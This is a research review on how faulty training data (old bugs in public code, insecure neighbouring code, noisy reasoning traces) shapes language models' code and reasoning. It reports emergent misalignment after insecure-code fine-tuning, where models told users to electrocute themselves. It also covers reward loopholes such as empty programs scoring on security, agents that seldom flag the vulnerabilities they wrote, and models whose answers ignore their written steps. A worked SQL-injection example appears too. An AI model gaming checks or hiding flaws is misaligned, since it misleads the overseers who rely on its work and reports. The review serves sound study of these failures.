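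However, programmers copy files between projects, and some copies keep a bug after the original project has fixed it. When a model is trained on both versions, the training data often doesn't show which came later.

Running a program also tests only some of what people care about. Two programs can return the same results even though one exposes users' passwords or is much harder to maintain. Teams disagree about matters of style, such as how to name variables or how much to comment, without either side being wrong, much as people disagree about values.

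### Old bugs in public code

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how much outdated code is in Stack v2, an open dataset for training models to program. They looked up its 583 million distinct files in World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. They counted the older version of a file as buggy if the note on a later change contained a word such as "fix" or "bug".

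About 17% of the files had a newer version, and about 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. This suggests that roughly 3% of the files, or 17 million, contain a bug that someone has since fixed. However, when Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of the supposed fixes, three were not clearly bug fixes. The bug-fix percentage also comes from a sample of changes rather than files, which gives extra weight to files that people changed in many projects.

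The method can't find bugs that nobody has fixed. About 62% of the files were first versions, and nearly 95% of those had never changed. Programmers rarely get a first version entirely right, so Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone used this code, though they have no direct evidence. A file with no recorded fix may therefore be less reliable than one with several.

Stack v2 also has a smaller, more carefully filtered version with 87 million files. Of these, 19,944 (about one in 4,400) have newer versions that fix known security vulnerabilities, counting only fixes whose notes gave the vulnerability's official catalogue number. Half of the updates to files in Stack v2 dated from June 2020 or earlier, so many corrections were available long before the dataset's release in 2024.

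Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with their newer versions, but they did not train a model to test this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on code quality and found some evidence that cleaning works. In one controlled pretraining experiment, removing code that failed to compile made the model's code more correct. In another study, removing syntax errors from the training data reduced the share of invalid programs only from 7.13% to 6.68%. Developers can apply such filters to code automatically, but a compiler cannot detect false claims about vaccines in ordinary text.

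### Whether models write the bug or its fix

An audit shows which bugs a model could have learned, but not which ones it repeats. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied this repetition with 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects. Each bug, such as a wrong number or a call to the wrong method, was in a single statement.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues first used Data Portraits to estimate which versions of the code, buggy or fixed, were in Stack v2. This tool stores a compact fingerprint of each consecutive 50-character block in a file. Any 99-character passage must contain at least one complete block, so they extended shorter snippets to 99 characters with the surrounding code. The tool reports a false match about 0.1% of the time. A matching block could also leave out the few characters that distinguish a bug from its fix, in which case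 both versions would count as seen.

| Versions found in Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of changes to the project before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The dataset contained 27% of the fixes and 19% of the bugs. Bugs that appeared without their fixes had usually gone unfixed for a long time, so people had more opportunity to copy them.

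Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested five base models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, all trained at least partly on Stack v2. They gave each model the code before the faulty line, had it write five continuations at temperature 0.8, and counted exact matches with the bug or the fix. The models reproduced bugs far more often than fixes in all four groups of pairs, even where they had seen only the fix. They reproduced bugs most often where they had seen only the bug. Having seen only the fix made StarCoder2 models slightly more likely to write it, but made little or no difference to SmolLM3.

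A model that repeated whichever version was more common in its training data should have written more fixes than bugs. But every pair in the test comes from a place where a programmer had made the mistake. The preceding code may make that mistake more likely, so a model that has learned what programmers write in similar places would often make it too. This is still frequency matching, but based on similar contexts rather than exact copies of the line. Because the test excludes places where programmers were right the first time, it does not show that models write more buggy lines than correct ones in general.

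### Why the probabilities seem to favour the fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two versions of each line. Some of these measures favoured the fix, which seems to contradict what the models wrote. The table shows how often three measures favoured the fix in StarCoder2-7B.

| Measure | Only fix seen | Only bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
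| Lowest token probability in the line | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |

They conclude that a model may "know" that the fix is more probable and still write the bug because of how the software samples its output. But the measures do not show that the fix was more probable as a whole. The probability of a line is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a buggy line has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and each of the three tokens in its fix has a probability of 0.4. The lowest token probability is higher in the fix, but the model will write the bug with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.162$ and the fix with a probability of $0.4^3 = 0.064$.

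The lowest-probability measure also favoured the fix more often when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix. The groups contain different pairs, but the opposite result would be more likely if the measure mainly reflected what the model had learned from the fixes. Buggy lines may be more likely to contain one unusual token. The geometric mean adjusts for length but is closer to the probability of the whole line, and it changed with exposure as expected.

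When the model had seen neither version, the fix had the higher geometric mean in 57% of pairs. This is modest evidence that the model had learned something general about correct code. SmolLM3's figure was 56%. The paper's figures for a third model, Mellum, need checking because they differ between the geometric mean and perplexity. One is the reciprocal of the other, so they should always rank the two versions the same way.

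The type of bug also mattered. The models reliably favoured the fix when the bug was a wrong operator. When it was a wrong number, Mellum favoured the fix by geometric mean in 87 of 118 pairs if it had seen only the fix, but in 56 of 158 if it had seen only the bug. This is probably because the surrounding code often shows which operator is needed but gives few clues to an arbitrary number, so the model has to rely more on memory.

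StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters gave similar results, but that range is too narrow to predict how the largest models would behave. The test is hard to repeat on leading models because few of them have open training data. In October 2025, only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard did, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

### Copying bugs from the surrounding code

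Researchers can test newer models without access to their training data by putting faulty code in the prompt. Two studies that did this seem to disagree. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities. The otherwise identical prompts asked for code in a similar style or with a related purpose. Vulnerabilities were only 1.0 to 5.5% more common after the vulnerable version, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The baseline rate was about 45%, so the models often wrote insecure code even without a vulnerable example to copy.

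The detailed counts make copying more plausible than that conclusion suggests. On average, each model produced about 48 vulnerabilities only after seeing the vulnerable version and about 31 only after seeing the patched one. Wu and colleagues used a test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated. A test that compared the two results for each function might have found a small but real effect.

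Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested coding agents, models that can explore a project and edit its files. They removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the relevant safety check or lacked it. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the error.

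Across 20 tasks and five leading models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, although the task was the same. These tasks had no neutral version, so the difference combines the harm from insecure examples with the benefit from secure ones.

Sun and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment in which agents wrote new web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need to consult. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. These changes are much smaller and closer to what Wu and colleagues found. The effect seems to depend on how much the task requires an agent to use the surrounding code. A model can ignore a single function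 in a prompt, but an agent filling a gap in a large project has to learn how the project handles memory.

The amount of code and the method of judging it could also help explain why the results differ. In the web experiment, the effect grew when Sun and colleagues increased the number of neighbouring applications from one to five and told the agents to follow their style. They also ran attacks on the code, whereas Wu and colleagues used a prompt to detect vulnerabilities, which may have missed small differences. Weaker models are an unlikely explanation, because the agents that copied vulnerabilities were newer and more capable than the models that seemed to resist them.

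The agents mainly copied specific patterns. Neighbouring applications had little consistent effect when their vulnerabilities were of types that did not apply to the new task. Source inference might predict a broader effect, in which insecure code leads the agents to imitate a careless programmer and make other kinds of security mistakes too. Telling the agents to follow the existing style increased the influence of both secure and insecure code. Telling them to be careful with existing code reduced the influence of secure code as well as insecure code.

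Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similarly vulnerable code elsewhere. An explanation given afterwards may not describe the real cause, but this one agrees with the experiment, in which the researchers changed only the similar code. The agents rarely volunteered a warning: Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

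The agents could therefore recognise an error they had just made. Vulnerable code in the project affected what they wrote even when they knew enough to reject it, so asking for a separate review is an easy way to catch some of these errors.

### Training against automatic checkers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the code that programmers wrote, whether or not that code works. Developers can then use post-training to reward code that works. In a minimal example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test within three seconds and 0 otherwise.

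In each round of training, the model writes several programs for a problem and the checker runs them. The training procedure then makes programs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $y$ for problem $x$, and $R(y)$ is the reward, the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,R(y).$$

This sum is highest when the model gives all its probability to programs that pass. How often each program appears in the pretraining corpus is not part of the formula. An idealised round of training changes the probabilities to

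$$q_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(y')}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. With $\eta = \ln 2$, each round doubles the odds of writing a program that passes.

Suppose 90% of the public code for some task contains the same bug and 10% is correct. A model that matches these frequencies writes correct code 10% of the time. After five rounds of training with a checker, it would write correct code 78% of the time, and after ten rounds more than 99%. A checker can therefore overcome a coherent error that is much more common than the truth. Sampling at a low temperature can't do this. Proof checkers can do the same in mathematics as checkers do for code.

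The pretraining corpus still affects how well the model codes when reinforcement learning begins. If the model writes a correct program only once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing one. When every program in a batch fails, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes this problem even when the reward is the share of tests passed, because many programs fail every test. Training on easier, related problems can help, since the model may then begin to solve harder ones.

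The checker rewards a correct program equally whether the model reasoned it out or recalled it from its training data. But unlike a model that only predicts existing code, a model trained this way can earn a reward for a correct program that no one has written before.

### A function that passes its tests

A checker can reward only what it measures. Consider a function that looks up a user's number in a database by name:

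```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The tests add two users, Alice and Bob, to the database and check that the function returns Alice's number for "Alice" and nothing for "Carol". The function passes both tests and earns the full reward.

But the function inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. Suppose someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name. The command then asks for every user whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, the function returns everyone's number. He and colleagues use a similar flaw, known as SQL injection, as an example of how generated code can be insecure. A safe version sends the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

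```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions pass the tests, so they earn the same reward. Suppose that before training, 50% of the model's attempts fail, 30% pass but are insecure, and 20% pass and are secure. After ten idealised rounds of training, almost no attempts fail, but the share that pass but are insecure has doubled to 60%, and 40% are secure. The ratio of insecure to secure programs is still 3 to 2, so the frequencies learned in pretraining still determine how often the model writes each kind of passing program.

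A test with the name "O'Brien" would have caused the insecure function to fail, because the apostrophe breaks the command. Better tests can therefore catch some security flaws, but someone has to think of them. Developers can also reward security directly. *SecureCodeRL* uses

$$R(y) = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}}(y) + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}(y),$$

where $R_{\text{func}}$ measures whether the program works and $R_{\text{sec}}$ falls when an automatic scanner finds an insecure pattern. In the paper's pilot test, the scanner found no problems in any program, so the security term was the same for every model and could not distinguish between them.

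A security reward can create a new loophole because, as *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out, an empty program has no vulnerabilities. It would earn 0.4 under the formula above without doing anything. The paper's method therefore penalises code that is much shorter than the model's original answer or has a very different structure. Comprehensive tests for a large and varied set of tasks would take too many resources, so the method uses length and structure as indirect signs that the code still works.

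### Errors in the checkers

Tests can also give wrong results. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults in an earlier version. They set aside 73 tasks that they could not fix by rewriting the instructions, including 32 with insufficient tests. Training on tasks with insufficient tests could reward a model for incomplete solutions.

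Other tests reject good solutions. *SWE-sweep* (2026) describes a test that requires the exact wording of an error message from the original programmer's fix, so an equally correct fix with a different message would fail. A model trained on such a test would be rewarded for guessing one programmer's choices, which is the kind of imitation that checkers were supposed to replace.

Models can also write tests that check very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to speed up software and that projects accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

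Maintainability and style are even harder to check. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that a patch can pass its tests and still add duplicated logic or fragile assumptions. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), many patches that passed their unit tests later failed a project's wider checks because they violated its style or broke something else. A project can enforce its own style automatically, but another project may enforce the opposite style.

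He et al. counted 101 reported links between a flaw in training data and a flaw in generated code. Of these, 61 concerned correctness and six concerned robustness, maintainability or ease of understanding. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, so the shortage of evidence on maintainability does not mean that training data have little effect on it.

### From insecure code to ordinary conversation

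Training on insecure code can change a model's behavior outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

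Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither caused the same change. The educational version shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause it and that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. This fits source inference, because an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably not well-meaning in other ways either.

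The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger test, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

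The models' other behaviour also changed late in training, usually after they had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where this happened, stopping early avoided the change while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Testing a model after a short training run could therefore miss a problem that longer training would cause.

Later studies partly agree. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made all four of its models less aligned, including GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models of at most 70 billion parameters on insecure code and found that, on average, they gave no bad answers to the original eight questions. But a broader test found more discriminatory answers, so a zero score on the original questions doesn't rule out other changes.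 Model size can't fully explain the difference, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model among those most affected in the original study.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that harmful training data makes a model adopt an evil persona. They used the model's internal activations before that training to measure how close each test prompt was to the harmful data. After training, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that had simply adopted a new character should have behaved badly more evenly across subjects, and instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Harmful training data also caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when the same content was written as advice.

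These experiments show that a model can learn something from code that no functional test would reveal. They do not show that the ordinary bugs in public code make models hostile, because their training examples were consistently insecure, whereas the bugs in Stack v2 are mostly unintentional and scattered among hundreds of millions of other files.

Conversely, training on conversation can affect the code a model writes. Wu and colleagues trained two models further on online comments and then had them write Python functions. Automatic scanners found 16% more vulnerabilities than before when the comments were ordinary, and 34% more when they were toxic. The functions passed their tests at least as often as before, so a developer who checked only the test results would not have noticed the change.

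## Training on faulty reasoning steps

Developers train many current models on step-by-step solutions, often too many for people to read. Automatic checkers usually test only the final result, so solutions with mistakes in their steps can enter the training data. It therefore matters what a model learns from faulty steps.

### Answer, trace and computation

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from 0 after 96, so −1 becomes 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model might write the step 18 − 19 and then an answer. Three claims could be true of this output. The answer is correct if it is 96. The trace is valid if the written steps follow from the problem and lead to the answer. The computation is valid if the model arrived at 96 by sound steps, whether or not they are the steps it wrote.

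A model could write 18 − 19 but get its answer directly from the original sum, so that the trace is valid but had no effect. It could also write 50 − 19, which equals 31, and still answer 96. That trace is invalid, but the model may have done the sum correctly without writing it down. Researchers can judge the answer and the trace by reading the output, but to judge the computation they have to change something and see how it affects the answer, or examine the model's internal activations.

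### Two-step sums with corrupted steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small three-layer models from scratch on two million sums of this kind. Each example had a prompt such as 2 × 9 − 19, a written step and an answer. The researchers generated correct examples and then corrupted some of them. They replaced one of the two numbers being multiplied with a random number at a probability called the prompt noise, and replaced the first number in the written step at another probability called the step noise. They never changed the final answer, so a corrupted example still ended with the answer to the original sum.

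They used two definitions of faithful reasoning. Here $e_1$ is the prompt, $e_2$ is the written step, $f_1$ is the rule that turns a prompt into the correct step, and $f_2$ is the rule that turns a step into an answer. Under the first definition, a model is faithful if, for every prompt, it writes $f_1(e_1)$ and then the correct answer. This compares the output with the correct solution, but it can't show whether the written step affected the answer.

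The second definition covers prompts and steps that do not match. If $\hat f_2(e_1, e_2)$ is the model's answer after reading both, a model that reasons stepwise satisfies

$$\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2),$$

while one that skips the step satisfies

$$\hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(f_1(e_1)).$$

To be faithful in this stronger sense, a model must reason stepwise and also write the correct step.

Suppose a model answers 96 to the prompt 2 × 9 − 19, and an experimenter then replaces its reasoning step with 50 − 19. If the model uses the step, its answer changes to 31. If it skips the step, it still answers 96. The original step can't separate these two cases because it leads to 96 in both.

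Wang and colleagues found that the models could learn either behaviour, depending on the noise. The table shows approximately how often each part of a training example led to the stated answer in three of their settings.

| Prompt noise | Step noise | Prompt gives the answer | Step gives the answer | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 99% | Answers from the written step |
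| 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | Very uncertain when prompt and step disagree |
| 1% | 10% | 99% | 90% | Answers from the prompt |

They also trained models at four levels of prompt noise and eight levels of step noise, from 0.1% to 90%. At each level of prompt noise, the models relied on the written step until the step noise reached a threshold. Above it, replacing the step with a random one soon made much less difference to the answer. The threshold depended on how noisy the prompts were. This resembles source inference, with two expressions in place of two authors, because the model learned to use whichever expression had been more reliable.

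When the data had no noise, the prompt and the written step both predicted the answer perfectly, but the model used the written step. Models kept using it even when the prompt was slightly more reliable, so reliability was not the only influence. Wang and colleagues think that training favours the simpler rule, since answering from the written step takes one operation and answering from the prompt takes two. When they lengthened the prompts so that skipping the step took three operations, the models kept using the step at higher levels of step noise. The models also answered from the simpler expression when it came first and the longer one second, so its position did not explain the preference.

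### Better answers from a model that ignores its steps

With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the model learned the format within the first 1,000 training steps and then answered from the written step, with an accuracy of about 90%. Later it was uncertain for a time whenever the prompt and the step disagreed, and it ended up answering from the prompt, with an accuracy of about 99%. Someone who checked only the answers would have seen the model improve but missed that it had stopped using its written reasoning to answer.

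During the uncertain period, the model gave nearly equal probability to all 97 numbers when the prompt and the step disagreed. Its internal activations also differed between matching and mismatched examples. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. The model had clearly learned to detect the conflict, but its response was not optimal. When both kinds of noise are 10%, the prompt's answer and the step's answer are each right in about 47% of disagreements, so a model that matched frequencies would give nearly all its probability to those two. The model in that setting was still spreading its probability when training ended. A five-layer model began answering from the prompt without going through an uncertain period.

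A model that ignores its written step may still be calculating. These models had roughly 600,000 parameters, too few to memorise the answers to the million or more different prompts in their training data, so they probably carried out both operations internally.

Wang and colleagues also argue that shortcuts encourage models to skip steps. They tested this on problems such as (a − b) × c modulo 38, where the answer is often 0 if c is 0, 2 or 19. Changing the written step affected the model's predictions less on these problems than on others. This is weak evidence, because even a model that always used the written step would keep its answer on about half of these problems. When c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever the step is.

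### Correct answers with invalid traces

Models can also produce faulty steps when their training data contain none. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on problems from iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and can check every step of a solution. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

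The arithmetic is modulo 23. There are 3 + 18 = 21 manatees. Each has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, for a total of 39 organs per manatee, or 16 modulo 23. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, or 14 modulo 23. The checker accepts a trace if it defines every quantity before using it, calculates each one from the right inputs, makes no arithmetic errors and ends with the quantity the question asks for.

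The first model trained only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, it answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. That share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) with 23, the hardest level, where the model answered 58.0% correctly. Training for twice as long made little difference.

Of those 750 traces, 352 were malformed. Slightly more than half of the malformed traces looked sound on their own and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. None contained an arithmetic error. In one trace, the model had to add 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of the owl's cells. Both numbers were 0, so the result was the same.

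Most of the answers that stayed correct despite a wrong input did so through coincidences like this. Among 377 such traces on the hardest problems, the mistaken step still produced the right value in 234, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in 119. Zeros are common in iGSM, and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. A benchmark with fewer zeros might show fewer correct answers with invalid traces.

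A valid trace still made a correct answer more likely. According to the paper's counts for the hardest problems, the answer was correct in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of cases with an invalid one. A valid trace could come with a wrong answer because the checker did not test whether a step combined its inputs correctly.

### Traces from another problem and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on faulty traces, always with the correct final answer. In one set, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. In others, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest readable. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

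| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Whole trace shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
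| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on other problems' traces learned to write irrelevant ones. Asked about the bones of a shark, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It scored 82% on problems of familiar length, but most of these were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and only 30% of those with eleven. The model trained without traces scored higher, at 87.6%. On problems longer than those in training, both models did little better than always answering 0.

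Shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely lowered performance, even on the hardest problems. This setting scrambled about 21% of the tokens, because the researchers always shuffled whole sentences. The small gains over training on valid traces are not meaningful, since two models trained on valid traces differed by about ten points on the hardest problems.

No trace from these models passed the checker, because each began with an unreadable block. But the rest, which was most of the trace, was still a readable calculation, so these traces were much less faulty than a trace about canned peas, though both count as invalid. The block also kept the original names and numbers, which may have helped the model. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model still did much better than one with no trace, but its performance dropped a lot on longer problems. The trace probably helped because part of it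 still recorded intermediate results.

Models can also copy habits from traces that contain no mistakes. iGSM models wrote short solutions that calculated only what the question required. Earlier work treated this as evidence of planning, but it came partly from the training traces and the way iGSM poses its questions. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, it calculated 2.5 unnecessary quantities per trace on problems with 15 operations. They also took problems written for one question and asked the original model about a different quantity. It sometimes continued towards the old answer, although it still left out most irrelevant facts.

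### Mazes in which irrelevant traces help

Irrelevant traces had a very different effect in *Beyond Semantics* by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025). They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces recorded the work of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

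where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. A program could replay each trace and detect errors such as exploring a wall.

On mazes without loops, the model trained only on final paths solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on traces from other mazes solved 83.3%. On mazes with randomly placed walls, a second pair of models solved 56.2% when trained on correct traces and 89.1% when trained on traces from other mazes. The same two models solved 62.1% and 95.4%, respectively, of cave-like mazes, a type absent from their training data.

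Training on a mix of relevant and irrelevant traces was worse than training on either kind alone. As Valmeekam and colleagues increased the share of irrelevant traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a model can learn to ignore traces that never help, but struggles when traces help in some examples and mislead in others.

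As with the word problems, models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones, and did so more often as difficulty increased. In a test that controlled trace length, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces when the length was familiar, but 51.8% did on the hardest mazes.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised both models' accuracy but did not reliably make their traces more valid. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, the other model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, and its trace validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%.

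Puduppully and colleagues attribute the difference between mazes and word problems to calculations that depend on earlier results. A longer word problem adds more of these calculations, whereas an unfamiliar maze changes the layout within the same grid. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it writes the next token. Writing down intermediate results lets it build on them in later steps. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped with a task that a model could work on in parallel, but irrelevant text can't store the intermediate results that a long chain needs.

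### Wrong solutions as training data for larger models

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions written by people or by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They sorted the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the best test scores for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

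| Task | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | not available | 16% | 36% |

Solutions with wrong answers were more useful for training than correct human ones on all three tasks that had both, but the two sets also differed in style. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human mathematics solutions without changing their reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. Chandra and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from text close to what they would write themselves.

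Comparing the two sets from the same author is a fairer test of whether correctness matters. Training on solutions with correct answers gave better results on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on Countdown. The exception was school mathematics, where each set had only 594 examples and the difference was two points.

A solution's final answer doesn't reliably show whether its reasoning was sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Among ten with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One problem asked how many programmes of four courses a student could choose from six, if English and at least one of algebra and geometry were compulsory. The solution counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses, then counted the same three twice more under other descriptions, and added 3 + 3 + 3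 = 9. Nine is correct because three other programmes include algebra but not geometry and three include geometry but not algebra, but the solution never considered those.

To test more serious errors, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with its solutions that had correct answers. The 2-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics fell from 23% with no deliberately flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Making a quarter of the data flawed therefore lowered the score by five points, though Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerating that share because its score still matched the score from training on human solutions.

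### Where an error falls in the chain

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) varied which step was wrong. They trained small models on invented facts that combined two relations, similar to finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The models had to write the intermediate entity (here, the director) before the final one (the birthplace). Errors in only the final entity had little effect as long as they appeared in less than about 20% of examples. Errors in both entities did much more harm, even when only 5% or 10% of examples had them.

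The training data also contained each fact on its own, without noise, so the models had correct examples of the second step elsewhere. This may have made them more tolerant of noise than a model that sees the facts only in noisy chains. Chandra and colleagues describe a similar result by Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but only a few errors that corrupted every later step.

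A theory by Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, helps explain why small errors matter more in long chains. Suppose that a model applies the same learned rule at each of $T$ steps and writes $k$ tokens per step. If $R_i$ is its average loss on step $i$ when the earlier steps are correct, then its average loss on the final answer satisfies

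$$R_{\text{final}} \le C\,k\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the number of steps. As a simple example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, writes a fully correct chain of 15 steps 74% of the time and one of 23 steps 63% of the time.

Correct written steps greatly helped Qwen3-4B in experiments by Liang and colleagues. The model learned to apply a series of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. After training on three-step problems with written steps, it solved 99% of new three-step problems and 79% of nine-step ones. After training without written steps, it solved 76% and 5%. When the researchers kept the written steps but removed the record of the current input and remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. This fits the result from shuffled word problems, since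 in both cases the model lost information that later steps needed.

### Why some experiments find noise harmless

The researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. In the sums with 10% step noise and 1% prompt noise, final accuracy was 99%. From the answers alone, the noise would have seemed harmless, but Wang and colleagues also changed the written step and found that the model had stopped using it. Their threshold marks where a model changes how it reaches the answer, which need not be where it starts getting answers wrong.

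The model also needs another way to reach the answer. The prompts for these sums contained everything the model needed, and two operations were few enough to do without the written step. The same was true of short word problems, which models solved with irrelevant traces or no traces at all. When problems required 20 or more operations, the models could not do all the work internally, and badly damaged traces made them fail.

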